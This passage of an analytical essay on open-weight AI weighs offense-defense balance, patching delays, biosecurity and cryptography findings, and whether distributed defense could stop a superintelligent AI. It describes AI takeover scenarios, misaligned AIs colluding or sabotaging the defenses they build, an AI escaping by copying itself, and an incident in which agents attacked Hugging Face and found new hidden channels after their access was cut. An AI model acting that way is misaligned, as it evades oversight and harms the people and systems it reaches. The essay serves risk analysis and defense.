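$$P(\text{no warning}) = e^{-\lambda T}$$

With one attempt a year and an interval of one year, the chance is about 37 percent, which is far too high. Alexander expects AI to make attempts more frequent as well as more deadly. With four attempts a year, the chance falls to about 2 percent. These numbers are only illustrations, but his case for patience is much stronger if he is right about frequency. He adds that hacking alone will probably get people's attention first.

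The warning also has to lead to a response that works. A ban can stop developers from publishing the next model, but the one that caused the disaster will still be on thousands of hard drives. Amodei's argument against banning American companies from using Chinese models also applies, since criminals would ignore the ban and Chinese developers might keep publishing. Alexander's patience is therefore safest if the first open model to do serious harm can't do catastrophic harm, even after further training.

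Defensive technology would change his answer more directly than it would change Amodei's. He thinks supporters of open weights "have a point", because only a model on your own computer can truly belong to you, and he fears a future in which people are the serfs of AI companies. If defenders using AI can hold off attackers using it, no disaster will provoke the ban he expects. He would be shocked if defenders managed this, but he wants to give them the chance.

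If Alexander is right about the public, though, d/acc will have trouble paying for those defenses, since most of them must be in place before the disaster. He may even be too hopeful in expecting people to react strongly afterward. Buterin complained to Wiblin that, after Covid, vaccine programs had stalled and hardly anyone was seriously trying to filter indoor air. He thought many such measures would need no coercion and perhaps $5 billion of government money at most.

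## Whether defenders can keep up when capable models are open

Alexander and Amodei doubt that defenders would come out ahead if everybody had capable models, while the companies that signed the July letter expect they would. Scholars of conflict have a theory about this, and researchers have begun to collect evidence on hacking and biology. Defenders seem fairly good at finding problems but much slower at getting the fixes to everybody.

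### When both sides invest more

An open model makes skilled work cheaper for criminals and security teams at the same time. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe studied this kind of change by asking how the advantage shifts as both sides put in more resources. They argued that in several kinds of conflict, extra investment favors the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

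When two small armies face each other across a long land border, the defender has to leave most of it unguarded, so the attacker can look for a gap. As both armies grow, the attacker can push more troops through any gap, until the defender has enough soldiers to cover the whole border.

Software may behave similarly, as a simplified model shows. Suppose that a program has n flaws, and that attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with probability p, independently of each other. An attacker can use a flaw only if the defenders missed it, so the probability for each flaw is p(1 − p). The chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is then:

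$$P = 1 - \bigl(1 - p(1-p)\bigr)^n$$

If there are ten flaws and each side's tools have a 1 percent chance of finding each one, the probability P that attackers find at least one flaw defenders missed is about 9 percent. With tools that find half of the flaws, P rises to 94 percent. With tools that find 99 percent, P falls back to about 9 percent, because defenders also find nearly all of them.

So both camps could be right about different periods. Supporters of open weights can point to the late stage, when thorough searching has left attackers few flaws to use, and their opponents can point to the middle stage, when the search is incomplete. Nobody knows which stage real software has reached. Mythos Preview found an old flaw in OpenBSD, which is famous for careful security, and this suggests that human experts had left a lot undiscovered. Programmers also keep writing new code with new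 flaws, so defenders have to keep searching.

### Whether the balance has ever moved much

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok thinks people overestimate how much new technology shifts the balance between attack and defense. He points out that computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers have neither taken over the world nor disappeared. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. He also finds almost no long-run trend in war deaths per person from 1400 to 2013, although armies went from swords to airstrikes. His tentative explanation is that attackers have to defend themselves too. An invader must hold what it conquers, and a hacker needs good security, so a technology that favors attack may not favor any particular party.

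The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, praises Tabarrok for checking the claim against data but is less reassured. He objects that war deaths don't measure the balance, since wars can drag on and kill more people where defense is strong, as in the First World War. He also argues that even a temporary advantage can be enough to destroy a society, and that history has many examples of states that did this before losing their advantage.

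O'Keefe adds that the worst wars have become deadlier. No conflict before 1600 killed more than 100 people per 100,000 of the world's population, but several in later centuries did. One reader of his essay offered a different explanation, that countries now fight at the same time instead of in separate local wars. By the reader's figure, the English Civil War killed about 4.5 percent of the country's people but added little to the world total.

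O'Keefe was mainly concerned with an AI that attacks people on its own, but his point about temporary advantages also applies to misuse. Tabarrok's explanation is also weakest for the attackers who most worry opponents of open weights, such as terrorists who want to die in the attack and so have nothing to defend afterward. The stability he finds in computer security also required more money over time. By his own figures, American military spending on it grew about 4 percent a year from 1980 to 2020, or nearly fivefold in total. His history is therefore a reason to doubt predictions of sudden collapse, but not a reason to expect that defenders can manage without a great deal of extra work.

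### A different balance in each conflict

The Course Correct, a blog on catastrophic risks, argues that there is no single offense-defense balance. It uses a definition from the academic literature, the cost of a successful attack divided by the cost of preventing it. This ratio depends on who is fighting and what the attacker wants. For example, seizing half of a mountainous country might cost three times as much as defending that half. But if the country's population is too small to guard everything, seizing all of it might cost no more than defending it.

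The essay criticizes "naive defensive acceleration", the belief that safety is mostly a matter of building defensive technology faster. In its main example, a country builds impenetrable walls against one neighbor. Another neighbor has contagious biological weapons but has never used them, for fear that the disease would spread back across the border. The walls remove that fear, so a purely defensive project makes a far worse attack more attractive.

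The example is contrived, and by the blog's own account its lessons apply less to biology than to war between states. With a lone terrorist, for instance, everybody knows who the attacker is, and an air filter threatens nobody. The case for d/acc is therefore stronger against misuse by small groups than against rivalry between great powers. But the argument does rule out a general answer on open weights, because a model could help defenders of web browsers and attackers of hospitals, or defenders in computer security and attackers in biology.

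### Why the fix takes longer than the discovery

An attacker needs one flaw they can exploit, but a defender who finds the same flaw has to confirm it and report it to the software's maintainers, who write a fix and test that it breaks nothing else. Everyone who runs the software then has to install the fix. A hospital may not want to restart a scanner that patients are waiting for, and a factory may depend on a controller whose manufacturer closed years ago.

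Publishing a fix may also put people who haven't installed it at greater risk, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. AI speeds up this comparison, just as it helps defenders write and test fixes faster. It does much less to speed up installation, which depends on organizations such as hospitals being willing to restart their machines.

Browsers and phones already avoid most of this delay because they usually update themselves, and their makers can reach most users within days or weeks. This is one of the better reasons for optimism about open models, because it means the delay is often due to habit and money. Old equipment in power stations and clinics will be harder to update as quickly.

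### How far behind the open models are

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures hacking ability partly with network ranges, which are isolated imitations of real organizations' networks. An AI agent starts with little access and has to complete a long chain of steps to reach its target. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports AISI's results on a simulated corporate network with 32 steps. With the same computing limit, GPT-4o, released in 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 9.8.

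That spring, with a larger allowance, Mythos Preview completed the whole chain in three of its ten attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to finish one of AISI's full simulations, so the advance was not limited to one company. The simulations have no security staff fighting back, and agents are not penalized for setting off alarms. The results are worrying because they show that models can carry out long attacks on weakly defended networks, but they do not show that models can beat a well-defended one.

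All of these models are closed. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* estimated that two leading open models from China, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends, puts the lag in general ability at about 4 months. AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* put it at 4 to 8 months, using outside data.

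These estimates agree fairly well, but they are rough. AISI says its setup probably understates the open models' abilities slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them. However, Kimi K3 did much worse than the leading American models on ExploitBench. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* explains that this test uses 41 real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code, and measures how far a model gets toward exploiting each one.

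The two findings are compatible. The American models were newer than the ones AISI had matched with open models, so an open model several months behind should trail them. Hacking ability was improving so fast in 2026 that a few months could mean a large difference in scores. K3 also readily helped with offensive tasks, so its safeguards gave defenders no extra time.

The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* notes that the open models are also much cheaper to run than the closed systems they match. The lower price helps both a small charity checking its own software and a criminal trying thousands of targets.

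The lag between closed and open models determines how long defenders have to adapt. If it holds for Mythos Preview, which dates from April, an open equivalent would appear between August and November 2026. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports a similar warning from an AISI official, who said in June that open models might be only five to seven months behind.

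### A window of 4 to 7 months against a patching curve

Defenders often take months to fix flaws that attackers are already using. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* tracked vulnerabilities from a US government catalog of such flaws and found that 85 percent were still open 30 days after a fix became available. The share fell to 47 percent after 60 days, 20 percent after 180 days and 8 percent after a year.

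Suppose a closed model appears today and defenders immediately use it to find a batch of serious flaws. An open model with the same ability arrives 4 or 7 months later. The table shows the share of flaws that would still be unfixed when the open model arrives, assuming 30-day months and a constant rate of decline between Verizon's measurements. The second row allows three months for reporting the flaws and writing the fixes.

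| | Open model arrives after 4 months | Open model arrives after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes are ready on the first day | 31% still open | 17% still open |
| Fixes take three months to prepare | 85% still open | 31% still open |

The best case is worse than it looks, because an attacker needs only one open flaw. To extend the earlier model, let s be the chance that an organization has installed any given fix. The attacker can then use a given flaw with probability p(1 − ps). If there are ten flaws, the tools find 99 percent of flaws, and s is 83 percent, the chance that the attacker can use at least one flaw is about 86 percent. If the organization had installed every fix, the chance would be about 9 percent. Very good tools for finding flaws are therefore of limited use to an organization that is slow to install updates.

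This assumes that organizations miss updates at random. But careless organizations probably miss most of them, so the danger would be concentrated there and careful organizations would do much better than 86 percent. Verizon's curve may also be too optimistic for ordinary flaws, since it covers flaws that criminals are already using, which people hurry to fix. The curve predates the latest AI tools, which should shorten the three months.

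Still, a delay helps in this example. If fixes take three months to prepare, waiting from the fourth month to the seventh cuts the share of open flaws from 85 to 31 percent. This strongly supports Toner's view that developers should hold back the weights of a new frontier model for a while. It gives less support to holding them back forever, because after a year each additional month reduces the share of open flaws only slightly.

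### Proving that software is correct

Buterin hopes to escape part of this race through formal verification. If a mathematical proof rules out a whole class of flaws, even an attacker with a better AI model won't find any flaws of that class. In the earlier model, verification reduces n, the number of flaws, instead of helping defenders find them first.

People have formally verified small but important programs. *seL4* (Klein et al., 2009) describes a proof for the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of code, that took around 20 person-years. At that rate, verifying 30 million lines, fewer than the Linux kernel has today, would take about 69,000 person-years.

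AI could change formal verification more than it changes most defensive work. A model can write a long proof, and a small, well-understood program can check every step, so nobody has to trust the model. The developer can publish the proof so users can check it themselves. This suits d/acc very well, whether the model is open or closed.

But a proof covers only the properties in the specification. If the specification omits the rule that one user cannot read another's files, a program can meet the specification and still leak those files. A proof about software also relies on assumptions about the hardware it runs on. And organizations must replace their old code with the verified version, which causes the same kind of delays as patching. Verification is most promising for new systems and for small components that many others depend on.

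### Novices in a biology laboratory

In biology, the main fear is that a model will let untrained people do work that once required experts. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to a group that could use AI models or one that had only the internet. Participants worked in a real laboratory on tasks that resembled steps in producing a virus, and the researchers judging the results did not know who had used AI.

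The main measure was whether participants completed a core sequence of tasks. About four people in the AI group did (5.2 percent), compared with about five in the internet group (6.6 percent), a difference far too small to be meaningful. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded compared with 55 percent. When the researchers combined the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

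So the trial is good evidence that AI models of mid-2025 didn't turn most novices into capable virologists. It can't rule out a moderate benefit, or even a large one for rare, talented people. It is also weak evidence about people who already have laboratory experience, who may be more dangerous. The models are now more than a year old, and no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models has appeared.

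Results on tests of knowledge look more worrying. AISI found that models first matched PhD-qualified experts on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024, and later outperformed them by up to 60 percent. Models also give increasingly useful help during laboratory work. In the randomized trial, however, participants had to turn advice into physical skill. Nobody knows how quickly better advice will overcome that difficulty, and this is the main uncertainty in predicting how much danger an open model would add.

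Defending against biological threats is slower than patching software. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid virus in January 2020, and regulators authorized the first vaccines that December. Eleven months was exceptionally fast for a vaccine, yet only about half of the world's people had a full initial course by the end of 2021. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international funder of vaccines, wants to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Even then, billions of doses would have to be made and distributed, and scientists usually cannot design a vaccine until they know what it must protect against.

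People can install air filters before an outbreak, and a portable one works within hours of delivery. Upgrading building ventilation takes far longer. If ventilation equipment lasts 20 years and owners upgrade only when they replace it, about 5 percent of buildings change each year, or about 3 percent in 7 months. If each upgraded building cuts transmission by a factor of 4, as Buterin suggests, and transmission is spread evenly across buildings, total transmission falls by about 2 percent in those 7 months. Without a program to replace equipment early, ventilation upgrades would therefore accomplish very little in an adaptation window of 4 to 7 months.

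The evidence of harm is weaker in biology than in hacking, but the case for caution is at least as strong, because an engineered epidemic might kill millions before a vaccine arrived, whereas defenders could recover from many computer attacks by restoring their systems. Developers who want to hold back an open biology model until society can cope with it should expect to wait years, unless governments pay for faster preparation.

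### The cryptography findings of late 2026

In the last weeks of 2026, people had to decide how to handle AI discoveries about cryptography, the mathematics that secures online messages and payments. Cryptographic fixes take years to spread, so the value of giving defenders a head start is unusually clear.

Much of today's encryption relies on problems that ordinary computers can't solve but a large quantum computer could. Nobody has built such a machine yet, but organizations are preparing by moving to post-quantum cryptography, including the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Their security depends on search problems that appear to be very hard on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Both use structured lattices, which have an extra algebraic pattern that makes the standards more efficient.

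On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results found using unreleased Claude models. One describes a quantum algorithm that exploits the pattern in structured lattices. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes the company as saying the method is "still dramatically slower" than existing attacks at the sizes people use. Anthropic nevertheless said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. The other three papers raised its confidence in lattices without the pattern.

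Outside experts largely agreed. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers formed to review such discoveries, calls the amount of computation the attack needs "galactic". Breaking even the smallest versions of the standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with over 300 digits. But the amount of computation grows much more slowly than experts expected as one measure of the lattice increases, and the group thinks researchers will probably improve the algorithm soon. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum systems, combining methods based on different mathematics, and designing software so that engineers can replace a broken method quickly.

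Two days later, the NSA, America's electronic intelligence agency, and two other US offices warned in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They said the advances did not present an immediate and widespread threat. The offices did not name the cryptography, and Matishak and Martin (2026) pointed out in *Feds*, an article in the security publication The Record, that it wasn't clear whether they meant Anthropic's papers. The NSA referred to more than one company, and its guidance left the lattice standards unchanged.

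La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, as saying that his company had been briefed on "a big deal" and could not yet give all the details. The experts Geller (2026) interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to upgrade quickly, and the public evidence supports no stronger conclusion.

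Buterin objected to the secrecy and wanted the researchers to publish through an ordinary scientific process, according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Calls for Better Disclosure of Cryptographic Advances*. If a result is too dangerous to publish in full, he thinks they should at least name the affected algorithms and say how serious the problem is. Otherwise people compete for access to those who know, which he called "a toxic social game". Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who saw Anthropic's drafts, had a similar complaint and asked why it had fallen to people like him to reassure the public that the main cryptocurrencies were safe.

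Buterin also has a practical reason, which is that organizations can't replace a weak algorithm without knowing which one it is. Some tools that d/acc relies on may also need replacing. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers* reports his concern that the efficient forms of fully homomorphic encryption, the method behind the Cursive app, use the affected kind of lattice, though a slower form does not. He wants researchers to develop alternatives now, while the attack is still impractical.

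Naming an algorithm tells everybody where to look, which is riskier now that a spy agency or criminal with a capable model can concentrate its search there. Software researchers usually handle this by warning the people who can make the fix first and the public later. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* explains that the company did this with an earlier attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, telling its designers in June and publishing in July. That was relatively easy because few people could have depended on a system that was still a proposal. With widely used encryption, nearly every company and government must make the fix, so a private warning cannot reach them all.

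The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, expects AI to keep producing dangerous capabilities that nobody planned for, and thinks some could be terrifying if closed American models did not have a large lead. A company that finds a weakness first can warn defenders before its rivals discover it. If the best models were open, every government and criminal group could search for the same weaknesses on the day of release.

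The lead helps only if the company discloses what it finds and keeps its models secure. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes Philip Reiner, head of the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, as saying that the labs had disclosed responsibly but now need to protect their models like national security assets. He also warned about data that adversaries have already stolen. Spies can store encrypted messages today and read them once they have a method, and no later upgrade will protect those messages. Defenders therefore need to install the fix before anyone discovers the attack if their secrets must last for decades.

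Even a good lead for closed models over open ones is shorter than the time defenders need for major security upgrades. Cloudflare's *Prepping for post-quantum* (2025) says the company had offered post-quantum encryption since 2022, and that over 35 percent of its human web traffic used it in 2025. That is respectable progress for three years, helped by browsers that did much of the work automatically. American agencies have until 2030 to move key exchange in their most important systems to post-quantum methods, until 2031 for digital signatures and until 2035 for everything else. An open model that arrives 4 to 7 months after a closed one would come years before the agencies finish.

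Buterin and Mowshowitz disagree less here than they may seem to, because a discovery can be published without the model that made it. Anthropic released its lattice papers and kept the models private. Cryptographers could check the results and start on replacements, while others could not use the same model to find the next attack. This gives Buterin much of the openness he asked for and preserves the lead that Mowshowitz values. It also leaves Anthropic to decide which discoveries the public hears about and when.

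## Whether distributed defense can hold against a superintelligent AI

A person who attacks with an open model has roughly the same tools as a defender who downloads it. Loss of control is harder to defend against, because the attacker is the AI itself, and it may be more capable than anything the defenders have. Many safety advocates who like d/acc think it has no answer to this danger. Buterin gave his fullest answer in July 2025, in an essay responding to the *AI 2027* scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo (2025), a former OpenAI researcher and the scenario's lead author, reposted the essay with his own comments the same month in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, and several other researchers joined the discussion.

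### The case against relying on defense

People build defenses against attacks they can imagine. Air filters stop airborne germs, and a formally verified program is free of the flaws that its specification rules out. A superintelligent AI could look for an attack that neither covers. Critics don't think they need to name such an attack. Abram Demski, one of the researchers who answered Buterin, expects the AI's method would probably be better than any specific plan a human could come up with. In the same way, a chess player can be sure of losing to the best computer without being able to predict its moves.

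The objection is hard to answer because Buterin can only show how to block attacks that somebody has described, but it doesn't prove that the AI would win. A good player can still beat a chess computer if the computer starts with few enough pieces, and a society with clean air, secure software and independent power supplies similarly gives an attacker fewer weaknesses to exploit. Nobody knows how large a handicap would be enough.

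Critics also expect a takeoff, a period in which AI improves very rapidly, to favor offense. Some also argue from physics that blowing up a building takes far less effort than making one that survives the explosion. States cannot make their cities indestructible, so they have mostly relied on threatening to retaliate. Retaliation is a much weaker threat against an AI that has copies in many countries and no cities of its own.

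The physical argument doesn't apply as well to information, which is easy to copy and hard to destroy completely. Rapid growth could also give both attackers and defenders more resources. The critics' best reply is that one side might use those resources faster, because a responsible owner would hesitate to turn much of the economy over to military production and a ruthless one might not.

### Buterin's answer

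Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the darker of its two endings, a fictional American company called OpenBrain wrongly believes it has aligned its AI. The AI wins the trust of the company and the government, and makes a deal with the equally misaligned AI of a Chinese rival, DeepCent. Their joint successor, Consensus-1, takes control of the world and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

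Buterin accepts most of this for the sake of argument but disputes the last step. Consensus-1 would have to win through hacking, plague or persuasion, and he thinks people can make each of these much harder. He also finds AI 2027 inconsistent, because it predicts cures for cancer and even aging by 2029 but leaves everybody's defenses about where they are today. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can also install filters and sensors in buildings.

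Buterin is most confident about defense against hacking. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he imagined developers running a perfect bug-finding AI on all their code before publishing it, which would leave attackers with nothing to find. Wiblin suggested that this advantage might be limited to conflicts between machines, because when an AI finds a weakness in the human body or mind, nobody can rewrite it almost at will, as programmers can with faulty code.

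Buterin's solution is to put protective software between people and the things that might harm them. One example he gave is Rabby, a cryptocurrency wallet. Before a user sends a payment, Rabby simulates the transaction, shows the likely result and warns about unfamiliar recipients. He said it had already stopped some scams. But recognizing an unfamiliar address is far easier than recognizing that a brilliant argument is misleading. To detect misleading arguments, he thinks people will need an AI nearly as capable as the one trying to persuade them.

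His figures for plague are uncertain too. In the interview, he guessed that filtering might cut a virus's R₀ from 18 to "nine or even less", a factor of about 2, but a year later he assumed a factor of 4. With a factor of 2, his combined measures would cut transmission 9-fold instead of 18-fold, and each case of that virus would still infect two people. He also told Wiblin that attack and defense in biology both advance in sudden steps. Much better air purification might limit how fast any airborne disease can spread, but he offered no defense against attackers who moved beyond biology to advanced nanotechnology.

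Still, defenses can be useful without guaranteeing a human victory. If an attack would probably fail at least in part, an AI that already has a comfortable position risks losing it by attacking. Buterin therefore sets a lower standard than a clear human victory. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the AI believes the defenses would work.

### Who would build the defenses

Kokotajlo concedes that careful preparation could defeat any particular strategy, including a bioweapon, and that a rival company with a friendly superintelligence could put the countermeasures in place quickly enough. He also suspects that a real conflict would be messier than the one in *AI 2027*, which kept the conflict simple partly to save words.

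Kokotajlo doubts, however, that the friendly rival would exist. In his account, the two leading companies and their AIs spend 2028 buying, merging with or crushing their competitors. The wonderful technologies of 2029 still arrive, but nearly all come from AIs working together against humanity. AI 2027 never spelled this out, so Buterin had some reason to see a contradiction, but there is none if Kokotajlo is right about the concentration of power.

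An AI that develops the defenses can also weaken them. Kokotajlo expects that it would fund many d/acc projects with great publicity and neglect the ones that would stop it. Tom Davidson, another researcher in the discussion, thought OpenBrain's employees might catch this. They could ask the AI for the 50 most promising defenses, have human experts draw up their own list, and treat any excellent idea the AI had missed as a warning sign.

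Kokotajlo compared this to the public's position toward OpenAI today. He thought OpenAI might well be doing none of the top ten things outside experts would suggest to avoid gaining unaccountable power, and that this still wouldn't persuade most people that it had bad intentions. Lukas Finnveden objected that a company's staff have far more control over their AI than a few nonprofits have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted that the situation would be different if everyone at the company distrusted the AI, but he had been imagining leaders who trusted it and a few worried junior employees.

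Their exchange gives a strong reason to build defenses early. A misaligned AI in 2028 could secretly build flaws into the design of a new air filter, but not into the design of one that people installed and tested in 2026. Kokotajlo agrees that there is more room for defensive technology if superintelligence takes longer to arrive. Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that people would use the time. He asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of delusions before some began developing them in long conversations with chatbots.

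Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, argued that the AI would have to keep people from discovering, perhaps for years, how to measure whether an AI is aligned. He thinks a true superintelligence could probably do this, but an AI only somewhat smarter than people might struggle. Defenders' chances are probably best while AI is at that earlier stage.

Buterin's plan also depends on who controls physical force. He wants local authorities to run police and other security services, using open-source technology where possible, so that no single AI can control them all. Kokotajlo thinks this might prevent a single decisive strike but wouldn't win the war that followed. France could make its power grid impossible to hack and still lose to a robot army built by the American and Chinese economies. Finnveden suggested that a government could at least buy AI for different military units from different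 companies. Kokotajlo expects the government wouldn't do this, because it would already trust OpenBrain and using several suppliers would slow it down in a race with China.

Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own scenario describing the defenses people start building now, where events depart from *AI 2027*, and how the AIs fail to take over by 2035 or so. He predicted that Buterin would have trouble explaining who builds the tools that resist persuasion, since nobody could do it before 2028 and by then the leading AI might be undermining them. *Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline*, by a reader called shanzson, takes up the challenge with a scenario inspired by Buterin, though it gives shanzson's own view. The challenge is fair because a defense that sounds plausible on its own may depend on something the rest of the scenario rules out.

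### What a small lead is worth

Kokotajlo fears that even an aligned AI would lose if it were six months behind. How much a six-month lag matters depends on how AI improves. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin points out that a lead widens when growth is faster than exponential.

Let x be an AI's capability on some scale. If capability grows in proportion to itself, then dx/dt = x. If more capable AIs are also much better at improving AI, growth might instead be proportional to the square of capability, dx/dt = x². From a starting value of x₀, the solutions are:

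$$x(t) = x_0 e^{t} \qquad \text{and} \qquad x(t) = \frac{x_0}{1 - x_0 t}$$

Suppose the leader starts at 1.0 and the follower at 0.9. The units of time are arbitrary.

| Time | Ratio under exponential growth | Leader under squared growth | Follower under squared growth | Ratio under squared growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.11 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.11 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.22 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 10 | 4.7 | 2.11 |
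| 0.99 | 1.11 | 100 | 8.3 | 12.1 |

Under squared growth, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The leader's capability would become infinite at time 1, which is impossible, so a shortage of chips, electricity or time for experiments must slow its growth before then. The example shows only what could happen before that slowdown.

In both cases, the follower reaches any given level about a tenth of a time unit after the leader, but under squared growth the same delay means a growing difference in ability. Open models could therefore stay 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones throughout a takeoff while becoming much less useful against them.

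The equations leave out everything that helps followers catch up, such as published research, distillation and employees who change jobs. This is one reason Buterin wants society to push for technology to spread. The equations also leave out sudden breakthroughs, which he considers the worst case because whoever makes one could use it to find the next before anyone else does.

Davidson thought that a six-month lead wouldn't matter much, because installing physical infrastructure across the world takes years, and so would a takeover. If an AI's industrial power doubles every two years, a six-month lead makes it only about 1.2 times as strong as its rival, but 64 times as strong if its power doubles every month. Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree mostly about which growth rate is closer to the truth, and evidence from today's economy can't settle it.

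Kokotajlo would feel better if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. But at least one of them would still need an aligned AI, and he expects the extra work of aligning it to set a company back more than three months. If so, the AIs near the frontier would be the least likely to be trustworthy.

### Whether rival AIs would protect people from each other

Supporters of decentralized AI often hope that many AIs will keep one another in check. Finnveden thinks that if all of them are misaligned, they would more likely cooperate to overthrow humanity and share the gains. Demski doubts that even hundreds of AI companies would help much, because they would all train their AIs with similar methods on similar data.

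Davidson asked why an AI would side with other AIs when it could make a deal with people. Only one AI would have to inform on the rest. He argued that humans can offer contracts and courts that they are committed to upholding, whereas AIs plotting to break the law have less reason to trust each other's promises. Thane Ruthenis, another participant, replied that people couldn't enforce a deal with a superintelligence, and that it could rig any tool it gave them for checking its honesty. Finnveden favored offering deals but doubted that humans would credibly promise enough, or could always tell which AI was telling the truth.

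Having AIs report on each other seems most useful while people can still understand the evidence. If one AI reports that another has tried to copy itself out of the company, investigators can look for traces of the attempt. They would have much more trouble if two superintelligent systems accused each other of hiding flaws in a design that no human understood.

### Two routes to takeover

In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Barten and Martin (2025) tried to match defenses to particular kinds of takeover. On the slow route, companies and governments use an AI so widely that they come to depend on it. The AI hides its aims, gains control of money and factories, and strikes when people can no longer resist. On the fast route, which they call a "blitz", a less capable AI escapes from the laboratory and tries to cause enough chaos to survive, for example by attacking power grids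 or blackmailing people. It might take this risk because its developer is about to replace it, or because it misjudges its chances.

They recommend protection for specific areas such as biology and computer networks, checks on AI systems themselves, and tools that help people make decisions in a crisis. In their invented example, a logistics AI passes its developer's safety tests and then secretly spreads copies of itself. Someone else's security software detects odd network traffic, a separate monitoring system detects unusual use of computing power, and operators isolate the AI before it can do serious harm.

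The layers of defense make up for each other's failures only if the AI has to get past several of them. Barten and Martin warn that if the AI can win in one area, and winning there is enough for a takeover, strong defenses everywhere else are useless. They call this the "single domain theorem".

Suppose, for illustration, that there are five such areas, each with three layers of defense, and that each layer misses one attack in ten. If the layers fail independently, one attack in a thousand gets through all three, and an AI that tries all five areas has about a 0.5 percent chance of breaching at least one. If the layers share the same weakness, any attack that passes one passes all three, and the chance rises to about 41 percent. This difference is a good practical reason for decentralization, since products from different makers are less likely to have the same flaws. Decentralization helps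 less if the makers all rely on similar AI models.

Barten and Martin also point out that defenders have to obey the law. A security company can protect its client's computers but usually can't break into a stranger's to shut down a rogue AI. Police need evidence of a crime in their own territory, and an army that acts abroad may start a war. A rogue AI can steal money and computing power wherever it finds them. But defenders have some advantages, including public trust and help from the authorities.

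They rate biology as strongly favoring offense and computer security as moderately favoring it, with the other areas unclear or dependent on context. They describe these ratings as speculative and conclude that the overall balance is uncertain. The ratings are still a reason to doubt that alignment is the whole problem. If offense has the advantage and many people have powerful AIs, some owner might deliberately use an obedient one to take over.

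Seth Herd, who commented on their analysis, thought defenses like these would work against AI of roughly human ability but not against a superintelligence that can invent and plan far better than people. He expected them to add months to years of safety. That is much less than Buterin hopes for, but even a year could be valuable if researchers used it to learn how to align the next generation of AI.

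### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 offers some evidence, though about much weaker systems. According to Fortune (2026), it lasted from 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that AI-assisted monitoring had raised the alarm, and that the company had removed the intruders and replaced the affected passwords and keys. The company did not know whose model was responsible.

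OpenAI did not know at first who was behind the attack on Hugging Face. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs the events from a talk OpenAI gave in August. On the day the attack was announced, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether it had been affected too. On 19 July, OpenAI identified an attack on its own systems. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found while investigating, and learned that Hugging Face had already canceled them because the attackers had used them. OpenAI realized only then that its own agents had carried out the attack.

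The victim warned the public four days before OpenAI understood what had happened, and OpenAI might have taken much longer without the victim's help. OpenAI also had an earlier chance to catch the problem. Its agents had been leaving messages for one another on its systems since May, and it cut off their access on 4 July after they caused an outage. By 8 July they had found another way to communicate. This is good evidence for d/acc's view that many organizations should be able to detect attacks themselves rather than rely on AI companies to supervise their own models.

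The incident is also evidence for letting defenders run open models. Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests for containing real attack data. Its staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own computers and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. A model that was probably less capable than the attackers was good enough for this job, though reading the records of an attack is easier than stopping one. Hugging Face added that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

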